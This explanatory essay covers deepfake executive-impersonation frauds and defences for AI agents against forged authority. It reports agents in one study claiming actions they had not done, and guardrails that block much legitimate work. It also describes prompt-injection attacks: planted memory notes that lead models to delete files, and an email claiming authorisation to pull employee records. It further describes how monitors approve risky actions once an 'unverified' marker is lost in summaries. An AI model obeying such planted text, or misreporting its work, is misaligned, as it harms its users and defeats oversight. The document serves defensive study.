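In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Then someone who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm phoned to confirm the instruction. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. The chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong.

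Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), based on reporting by *Corriere della Sera*, explains why the story was believable. The message mentioned technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting itself. The sum was normal for this kind of operation, and Fideuram manages €450 billion. The chairman also knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then listed the companies and accounts to pay.

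The chairman therefore had confirmation through three channels, apparently from two people, but the fraudsters had initiated contact on all three. A familiar voice used to be hard to fake, so it was about as good evidence as the director's login in the payment example. Now that fraudsters can copy a voice from public recordings, it is much weaker evidence unless the person checking places the call.

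The finance department carried out the transfers, so a second person was involved, but that person was acting on a genuine order from the chairman. Checking the chairman's identity would not have exposed the fraud, just as the models in the false-notice experiment could have confirmed that their user was genuine and still passed on a fraud. The finance department would have needed to check the transaction itself, for instance by calling Intesa.

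Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. It recovered about €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing. The published figures do not account for some €6 million. Il Post reports that a bank in China returned €40 million immediately, so a fast alert can limit the damage even after a transfer.

An earlier case in Hong Kong shows how a false confirmation can overcome suspicion. In 2024, an employee received a message about a confidential transaction and distrusted it. The employee then joined a video conference in which the head of finance appeared to confirm the request, and the company lost $25 million. The video was a deepfake that the fraudsters had generated with AI. The company was the engineering firm Arup, although Il Post calls it a financial institution. A call to the head of finance on a known number might have confirmed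 the employee's suspicion, but the fraudsters offered an easier way to settle the doubt.

Forged evidence had a similar effect in Multimodal-SEA, where it led agents to check more claims but also to fall for more attacks. Both results suggest that a company should accept only confirmations it sought itself.

### A personal question and a back office

Ferrari avoided a similar fraud in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that an executive received messages and then a phone call about a confidential acquisition, and that the caller sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

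The fraudster had chosen the channel, but the question still worked because the executive chose the test. In *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, Andy's impersonator chose the proof, a photograph. Personal questions are harder for agents to use, however, because an agent can only check answers against its records, and someone who has broken into those records can answer anything it asks.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (5 November 2026) announced charges against three men over frauds on companies around the world. Police had arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom, and extradition requests are pending. The allegations, which remain unproven, include a fraud at a New York investment bank that was stopped by someone other than the person targeted.

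Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies and stole about $129 million in total. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that accounting staff received an email that seemed to come from their chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, with an AI imitation of the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then sent the employee to a fake lawyer, who said where to wire the money.

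In October 2024, an employee of the New York bank went along with this and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the company's operations department stopped it at the last moment. About a month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method.

Both employees believed the story, so the outcomes differed because of what happened after they approved the payment. But Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that prosecutors do not explain why the New York back office stepped in. It may have phoned someone, noticed an odd account or been lucky. Two cases can't show how often a second approval stops such a fraud, but they do show that it can work when the employee is completely convinced and more caution on their part would not have helped.

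The back-office staff were also outside the conversation and had not heard the chief executive's voice or signed a nondisclosure agreement. Seymour, the chief executive agent in Project Vend, lacked this independence.

### Permission to delay

The alleged fraudsters prepared for an employee who wanted to ask a colleague. Brinsa quotes from a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls, in which the lawyer was to stress confidentiality because the company being acquired was publicly listed. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. Checking with a colleague would then have felt like going behind the chief executive's back.

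The attackers used the names of real lawyers, usually at very large firms. An employee who looked up a name would have confirmed that the lawyer existed, but not that the lawyer had made the call. To check that, the employee could have looked up the firm's phone number and called it.

Brinsa argues that companies should support employees who hold a payment to check it, even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. Hofling's nurses had no such support. A rule that requires a call-back every time gives staff an easy way to check without accusing the boss of being an impostor.

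An agent needs the same permission in its instructions. Instructions that forbade caution made most of the models in Kumar's experiment less accurate. The agent also needs a way to leave a payment pending while it does other work, since otherwise it can only pay or refuse.

### What happens when agents ask their users

Many agents already ask for approval before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally did so before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

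Whether people notice a dangerous command is a better test of how careful they are than their overall approval rate, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

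If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

This is almost as uninformative as the students' verdicts on spear-phishing links. The calculation combines real users with paid testers, so it is only a rough guide. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, and people may be more careful with their own projects.

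Anthropic found that 62% of users outside the study had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

Users paid more attention when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, and rejected 39% of plans. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but the contrast suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with a long series of small ones.

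### An automated approver

Anthropic's answer was to hand most approvals to another model. In auto mode, which it launched in March 2026 and began making the default that August, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. In the study, it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's figures also allow a comparison of who caught what:

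| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but about 5% of those it allowed, where a backup was needed. The 5% figure is based on only 116 commands.

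Anthropic has an interest in these results, since auto mode also lets its product work for longer without interruption. The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions by Claude Code that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

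In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said earlier as permission. The small model that Boots tested made a similar mistake.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps text planted in a web page or file out of the classifier's input. Similarly, the New York back office had not heard the caller's story.

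The same design would make the classifier a poor check on supplier fraud. If a user asks an agent to pay this week's invoices, the classifier sees that request and a payment to some account number, but not the supplier record or the email, so it can't tell which of them the number came from. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem, in which the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The equivalent for payments would be to let the classifier read the supplier record directly.

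### Making people read the prompt

Repeated login prompts cause the same kind of fatigue. Many companies protect accounts by sending a prompt to the employee's phone after someone enters the right password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger one prompt after another until the employee taps "approve", either by mistake or to make the prompts stop. Uber reported in 2022 that an attacker got in this way when a contractor accepted a request after turning down several.

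Number matching makes it harder for an attacker to get in by sending an employee approval prompts. The login screen shows a short number that the employee has to type into their phone. An employee who receives a prompt from the attacker's login attempt can't see the number, so a careless tap no longer lets the attacker in. The attacker can still phone the employee, claim to be from the IT department and read the number out. Logging in with a security key would prevent this attack.

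The method works because approving requires information that only a person in the right situation has. A prompt that made users copy a number from the same screen would slow them down without proving anything. An approval screen must also show the action that will actually run. Scott reports in *AISI* that Wiz Research got six coding assistants to display a harmless filename while writing to a different file.

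### Two ways to confirm the supplier's account

Suppose the company in the payment example lets its agent prepare payments but requires an employee to approve them. The agent reads the email from the false finance director, fills in the new account number and sends an accounts clerk an approval prompt. The prompt states that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has asked for the $40,000 payment today. The clerk has already approved 60 ordinary payments that morning and approves this one too.

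This design fails even if the clerk reads every word, because the clerk has no evidence for the change that is independent of the email. The agent's summary may also make the claim look better supported than it is, because the clerk sees a tidy statement from the company's own software instead of a message from an outside address. If approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, as in the Claude Code figures, it raises the odds that the change is real from 1:20 to about 1:18.

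A button marked "I have verified this with the supplier" would not help much, because the clerk could click it just as easily without checking. Asking the agent whether it had called the supplier would be little better, because the agents in SEA often reported doing things they had not done.

A better design prompts staff for confirmation only when an account number differs from the one on record. If the company pays 500 invoices a month and five of them come with a request to change the account, staff get five prompts instead of 500, each about something unusual.

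The payment stays on hold while an employee who has not handled the request calls the supplier. The employee's screen shows the phone number on file and when someone last confirmed it, but not the new account number. The employee asks the supplier to read out its current account number and types it in. Software compares this with the number in the pending payment and releases the money only if they match. It also saves the time of the call, the number dialled and the name of the person who answered.

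Hiding the new account number works like number matching, because the employee can't complete the form without getting the number from somewhere else. It also keeps the employee from asking a leading question. A busy person at the supplier might agree without checking that the account "ending in 4417" is theirs, but they can't read out a fraudster's account number by accident.

If the email is false, the supplier reads out the old account number and the payment stops. The company also learns that someone is impersonating its finance director and can warn its staff. If the supplier really has changed banks, the numbers match and the payment goes out, at worst a day late and at a cost of $200. If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold and the agent moves on to the next invoice.

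One call leaves odds of only 5 to 1 when the request came by email, so the company should also ask the real finance director, in person or through the payment system, before making a payment this large. The call alone would be enough for the $300 courier bill.

The design still depends on the phone number on file. If a fraudster has taken over the supplier's phone line, or has already persuaded the agent to replace the phone number on file, the call will reach an accomplice who reads out the number the software will accept. The agent that reads incoming email should therefore not be able to change the phone numbers that staff use to verify that email.

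## Security keys and permission checks outside the model

Call-backs and approval prompts only work if someone does the check properly. A security key, a small device that people plug into a computer or tap on a phone to log in, protects its owner even if a fake login page fools them. The equivalent for an agent would be a payment system that blocks payments to a fraudster even when the fraudster has tricked the model into requesting them.

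### Why a fake login page fails

Suppose a criminal sends the finance director a link to a copy of the company's login page. If the company uses passwords and texted codes, the director types both into the fake page. Because the code is valid wherever the director types it, the criminal's software can enter it on the real site, along with the password, before it expires.

A security key ties each login to one site:

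1. When the director registers the key with the real site, the key creates a secret number and a matching public one. It keeps the secret number and gives the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser adds the address of the site that is asking, and the key uses its secret number to sign both together.
4. The real site uses the public number to check the signature, and checks that the signed address is its own.

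W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for these logins, requires the signature to cover the site's address. On the fake page, the browser supplies the fake address, so the real site would reject the signature. The director can't bypass this by trying to be helpful, because there is no code to read out or type. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", and excludes typed codes because typing a code doesn't tie it to a particular session.

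Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how often extra login checks stopped real criminals who were trying to get into Google accounts. They matched stolen passwords to Google's login records from 2018 and found about 51,000 checks that phishers had faced and 453 that targeted attackers had faced:

| Extra check at login | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
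|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 10% | – |
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% (±28 points) | 2 of 2 |

Prompts may have worked better than texted codes because they show the device and location behind the login attempt, which gives the owner a chance to notice something odd. The wide margin of error for security keys suggests that phishers encountered them only about a dozen times. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's own summary of the paper, reports that no user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing, but the paper itself includes just two such attacks. Google also told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017, but that record has no comparison group. The strongest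 evidence for keys is therefore how they work, since a relayed login fails even if the owner is careless.

Keys also have a drawback. Among people who had turned on two-step login, 67% of security key checks succeeded, compared with 82% of checks by texted code. People who used their key almost never failed, so most of the unsuccessful checks probably came from people who gave up or switched to another method.

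A key also proves only who is logging in. In the payment example, the real director is sometimes wrong, so even a perfect key would leave odds of only 19 to 1 that the supplier has moved, when the agent needs 200 to 1.

### Training the model or checking its actions

AI developers disagree about what should protect an agent the way a security key protects a person. One approach is to train the model to rank instructions by source and to distrust claims of authority that it can't verify. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both include this approach. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec put OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's, and by default gave no authority to text in files, web pages or tool results. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions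 in such material as information and be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic.

Training works in situations for which nobody has written a rule. But ranking whose orders count doesn't establish who sent a particular message. If the company wants its agent to act on the finance director's emails, the agent still has to decide whether a given email came from the director.

The other approach assumes that text can't establish authority, because an attacker can write any text, so software outside the model must decide which actions to allow. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, argues for this wherever a guarantee has to hold regardless of what the model does. Leong also cites work by Geng and colleagues, who found that six models failed to follow the ranking. Appeals to authority, expertise and consensus influenced those models more than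 the formal difference between system and user messages.

OpenAI combines the two in its March 2026 post on prompt injection, but puts more weight on limiting the damage. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps refunds. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak private information fail because training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, software called Safe Url detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

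One attack in the post shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. An email about a company restructuring said the user's assistant already had full authorisation to retrieve employee records. This 2025 attack worked half the time in tests on ChatGPT.

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder calls the comparison misleading. It does hide the fact that a model, unlike a clerk, cannot easily tell a customer's letter from the company's rulebook. But OpenAI's conclusion that an employer should plan for some deceptions to succeed applies to both scams and prompt injection.

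### How consistently models judge authority

Leong tested what happens when the decision is left to the model. The paper first appeared in August 2026, and Leong corrected its main results in October. In the basic setup, an agent manages files and keeps notes in its memory. One note says to preserve a folder, but an attacker has planted another that claims official authority and asks for a deletion.

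Leong first looked for signs that models distinguish sources internally. Probes trained on the activations of four open models identified, with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, whether a passage was labelled as coming from the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or memory. But the probes were already nearly perfect at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, and their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers that separate messages. The probes were probably just detecting the labels. The result doesn't show that the models worked out which source to trust, or that the labels affected what the models did.

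The models' actions depended heavily on the setup, and the measured rates depended on how Leong counted. Across 29 models and 50 versions of the planted note, the same 14,294 trials gave three quite different averages:

| What counts as a harmful deletion | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A call that names the protected folder | 1.21% |
| A call that names it or a folder containing it | 12.9% |
| Any deletion call | 20.2% |

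Leong chose the narrowest definition before collecting the data and the middle one afterwards. The middle one is still the most sensible, because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. No real files were at risk in this test.

Small changes to the instructions could reverse a model's behaviour. Leong tested two versions of an instruction telling GPT-4.1-mini to examine its context before acting. The model deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with one version and in all 150 with the other, which was longer and ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request. The version of the provider's system may also matter. Under one set of conditions, GPT-4.1 made the deletion call in 1 of 126 trials on one version and in 16 of 74 on another.

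Attackers often did not need to forge authority. When nothing prohibited deletion, all ten models in one test acted on a casual note from a colleague who gave a reason but claimed no rank. Six of them followed this note more often than the forged official-sounding one. GPT-5.5 never followed a planted note full of emphatic official markers, but it followed a polite institutional notice 80.7% of the time and a calm request with no claim of authority 84.0% of the time. Like the students who distrusted crude phishing emails, it seems to have reacted to the style of the appeal.

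Claims of authority made a clearer difference when they appeared to lift a rule. In another test, the system prompt allowed only reading, but the user asked for a deletion. A note claiming that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised led to a deletion call in 53 of 150 trials, while an equally long note giving an operational reason for the deletion led to none. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 calls and GPT-5.5 made none, so this weakness may be less common in newer models. Companies should never let a message change an agent's permissions.

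### How "unverified" gets lost

In larger systems, one model often makes decisions based on another's summary. Suppose the agent that reads the false director's email correctly writes that the sender says the change of account is authorised, but that this is unverified. A second model shortens this for the company's records and leaves out the caveat, so a third model, acting as a monitor, reads only that the change is authorised.

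Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much the missing word matters. Eleven models acted as monitors and judged 40 risky actions, such as paying a $9,800 invoice that had no matching purchase order. Each action would be acceptable with real authorisation. Hu kept the action the same and changed only what the monitor read about its authorisation. Five of the monitors show the range of results:

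| Monitor | Approval with no claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the marking, these monitors treated a bare claim of authorisation almost exactly like a verified one. Only five of the eleven responded clearly to the marking. The others, like Mistral, mostly approved the action even with it. The unmarked version also left out who had made the claim, so the word "unverified" may not account for the whole difference. But naming the source was a poor substitute for the marking. When Hu kept only a note that the requester had reported the authorisation, Qwen2.5-14B still approved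 87% of the actions, compared with 16% when the marking said "unverified".

Even without an attacker, models dropped the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of cases when writing ordinary summaries, and in 36% to 90% when compressing notes for storage. When Hu ran a complete chain of summary, storage and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

A better summariser kept 98% of the warnings, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Some summaries stated the authorisation as a fact and mentioned only at the end that verification was unavailable.

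Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims did not reliably help either. It worked for two of the Qwen models, made a smaller one more vulnerable, and led Llama to refuse many safe requests even when their authorisation was marked as verified. The marking itself also led monitors to reject safe requests. Those in the full chain rejected between 47% and 100% of them with the marking in place, and none after it disappeared. Like the extra warnings in Bronder's tests, the marking could make a model more cautious without making it better at telling good requests from bad ones.

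Hu therefore argues that systems should store the verification status as structured data attached to each claim, which every step passes on and the monitor reads directly. A summariser could then rewrite the sentence about the supplier without changing the separate field marked "not confirmed". The proposal is sensible, but Hu did not build or test it, and most of the monitors were small open models.

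### A payment permit, step by step

A structured status helps most if software acts on it. Leong built a test system that checks both the records an agent reads and the actions it requests. For the supplier payment, the same design could work like this:

1. An employee confirms the supplier's account by phone. The payment system saves the number and attaches a code calculated from the whole record and a secret key. Changing one digit of the record would make the code wrong, and neither the agent nor an outsider has the key needed to calculate a new one.
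2. Before the agent reads a supplier record, software checks the code and discards the record if the code is missing or wrong. The false director's email can still reach the agent as a message, but it can't pass as a supplier record.
3. When the invoice falls due, the payment system issues a permit for one payment of $40,000 to the confirmed account that day. The model never sees the permit.
4. The email convinces the agent, which asks to pay the $40,000 into the new account.
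5. Software outside the model compares the requested account with the one in the permit. They differ, so it refuses the payment and asks staff to call the supplier.

The agent in this example is as deceived as the director on the fake login page, but the fraud still fails. CaMeL, a related design that Leong describes, also checks tool calls against a policy, and it prevents untrusted data from changing the agent's sequence of steps.

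Leong tested the file-deletion version with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1,350 trials on a real set of files:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned records | All 750 rejected before the model saw them |
| Attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder | All 83 blocked |
| Planted requests to delete files inside the permitted folder | Deletion in 31 of 42 trials |
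| Genuine, approved deletions | Completed in 120 of 150 trials |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because a check like this gives the same answer every time unless it contains a bug. Leong found one that let through a record dated ten minutes in the future. The test didn't include attackers who adapt to the system or steal its secret key.

Thirty-four of the 83 blocked attempts used a link that appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it. A simpler check that looked only at the text of the file path would have allowed all 34. A payment permit that contained only the supplier's name would have the same weakness, because a fraudster could change which account the name refers to. The permit should therefore contain the account number.

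Permits can't stop an unwanted action that they cover, as the 31 deletions in the third row show. The software had no way to check whether anyone wanted the deletions. Similarly, if the agent held a broad permit to pay a genuine supplier, a fraudster could persuade it to pay that supplier for goods that never arrived. A permit for one invoice, or a cap like OpenAI's refund limit, would reduce the loss.

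The code on a record has a similar limit, since it proves who saved the record but not that the contents are true. If the company's software automatically signed everything it copied from incoming email, the fraudster's account number would get a valid code.

### Blocking legitimate actions

Any check that can refuse a payment may refuse a genuine one. In Leong's test, 30 of the 150 approved deletions failed, but most of these failures came from a limit on the length of the models' replies, which cut off Claude in particular. With a higher limit, the three models completed 144 of the 150. Leong had no comparison without the checks, so it isn't clear whether they caused any of the remaining failures. (The higher limit also raised misuse inside the permitted folder from 31 to 36 of 42 trials.)

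A cruder system in the same paper blocked sensitive actions according to the labelled source of the request. This cut successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it had a much greater drawback, because it also blocked every harmless sensitive request that came from a user or a tool.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) explains how a guardrail can mistake legitimate actions for attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number strongly influences the payment but came from outside the user's request, and some guardrails treat that as a sign of attack.

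In 24 constructed cases, the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary detail changed. Moving that detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result raised the action's suspicion score in all 24. On average, this harmless move changed the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did.

One guardrail, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Another, AgentWatcher, cut successful attacks from 16% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%.

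These guardrails estimate what influenced a model, so their error rates don't apply to a permit check. A permit check would let the payment to Alice through if the account number matched a confirmed record, whatever had influenced the agent. But someone has to define the permission in advance.

This is fairly easy for supplier payments. Most invoices match an existing record and go through without a call. The check delays only changes of account, including genuine ones, until someone confirms them. But a user who tells an agent to "deal with my inbox" can't list every useful action in advance. Narrow permits would stop the agent from doing much of the work, and broad ones would leave more room for the kind of misuse in Leong's 31 trials. Training matters more for this kind of work because the model has to use judgement wherever permits are broad.

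### Answers that a source must support

A permission check can stop a payment, but it can't stop a deceived agent from passing the false story on to a colleague, who may then pay the new account by hand.

In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, Ren (2026) presents EG-VAR, a system that extends outside checks to answers. It labels an answer as verified only if the answer follows from data that a tool has actually retrieved:

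1. A tool looks up a value in a source, and trusted software records the query and the result.
2. A rule written in advance for that source states what the value means, for example that a number in a certain column is a supplier's current account.
3. The model proposes an answer, with a formal proof that it follows from the recorded values and the rules.
4. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects the proof. If no proof passes, the system declines to answer.

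The model can't create the tool records or the rules. Suppose a tool retrieves the false director's email. The system could then verify that the email contains a certain account number, but not that the supplier uses that account, unless someone had written a rule treating an email as proof of a supplier's account.

EG-VAR also addresses the problem Hu identified. It grades claims as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and no step can raise a grade. A conclusion can't rank above its weakest premise, so a plausible claim can't become a verified one just because another model has summarised it.

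Ren tested the system on 120 questions about tables, all chosen to be unambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 107 correctly from the table alone, 114 with tools and all 120 with EG-VAR. Ren also changed some tables to contradict well-known facts, for instance by giving Italy a tiny economy. This tested whether a model would abandon a fact in its source for one it remembered, though with no impostor involved. The number of answers that followed the table, out of 20, was:

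| Model and changes to the table | With tools | With EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, extreme changes | 16 | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6, subtle changes | 18 | 20 |
| Haiku 4.5, extreme changes | 20 | 20 |
| Haiku 4.5, subtle changes | 20 | 20 |

The advantage is six answers, all from Sonnet. Haiku, the weaker model, followed the table every time even without the proof system. With 20 questions, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%.

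These tests also made the task easier for EG-VAR by supplying a formal version of each question that Lean could use. When Sonnet had to translate the 120 questions itself, it answered 84.2% correctly, compared with 95.0% when it used tools without proofs. It mistranslated 3.3% of the questions and gave no answer to nearly 7%. Most of the other questions counted as wrong turned out to be ambiguous or had errors in the answer key. Mistranslation is the most worrying of these failures because the system can then correctly prove the answer to the wrong question.

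Ren's guarantee does not cover false data in the source or a badly written rule. If the supplier record already contains the fraudster's account number, and the rule accepts any number in the record, EG-VAR will label that account as verified. A better rule would accept only numbers that an employee had confirmed with the supplier, but the record would have to show which numbers had been confirmed.
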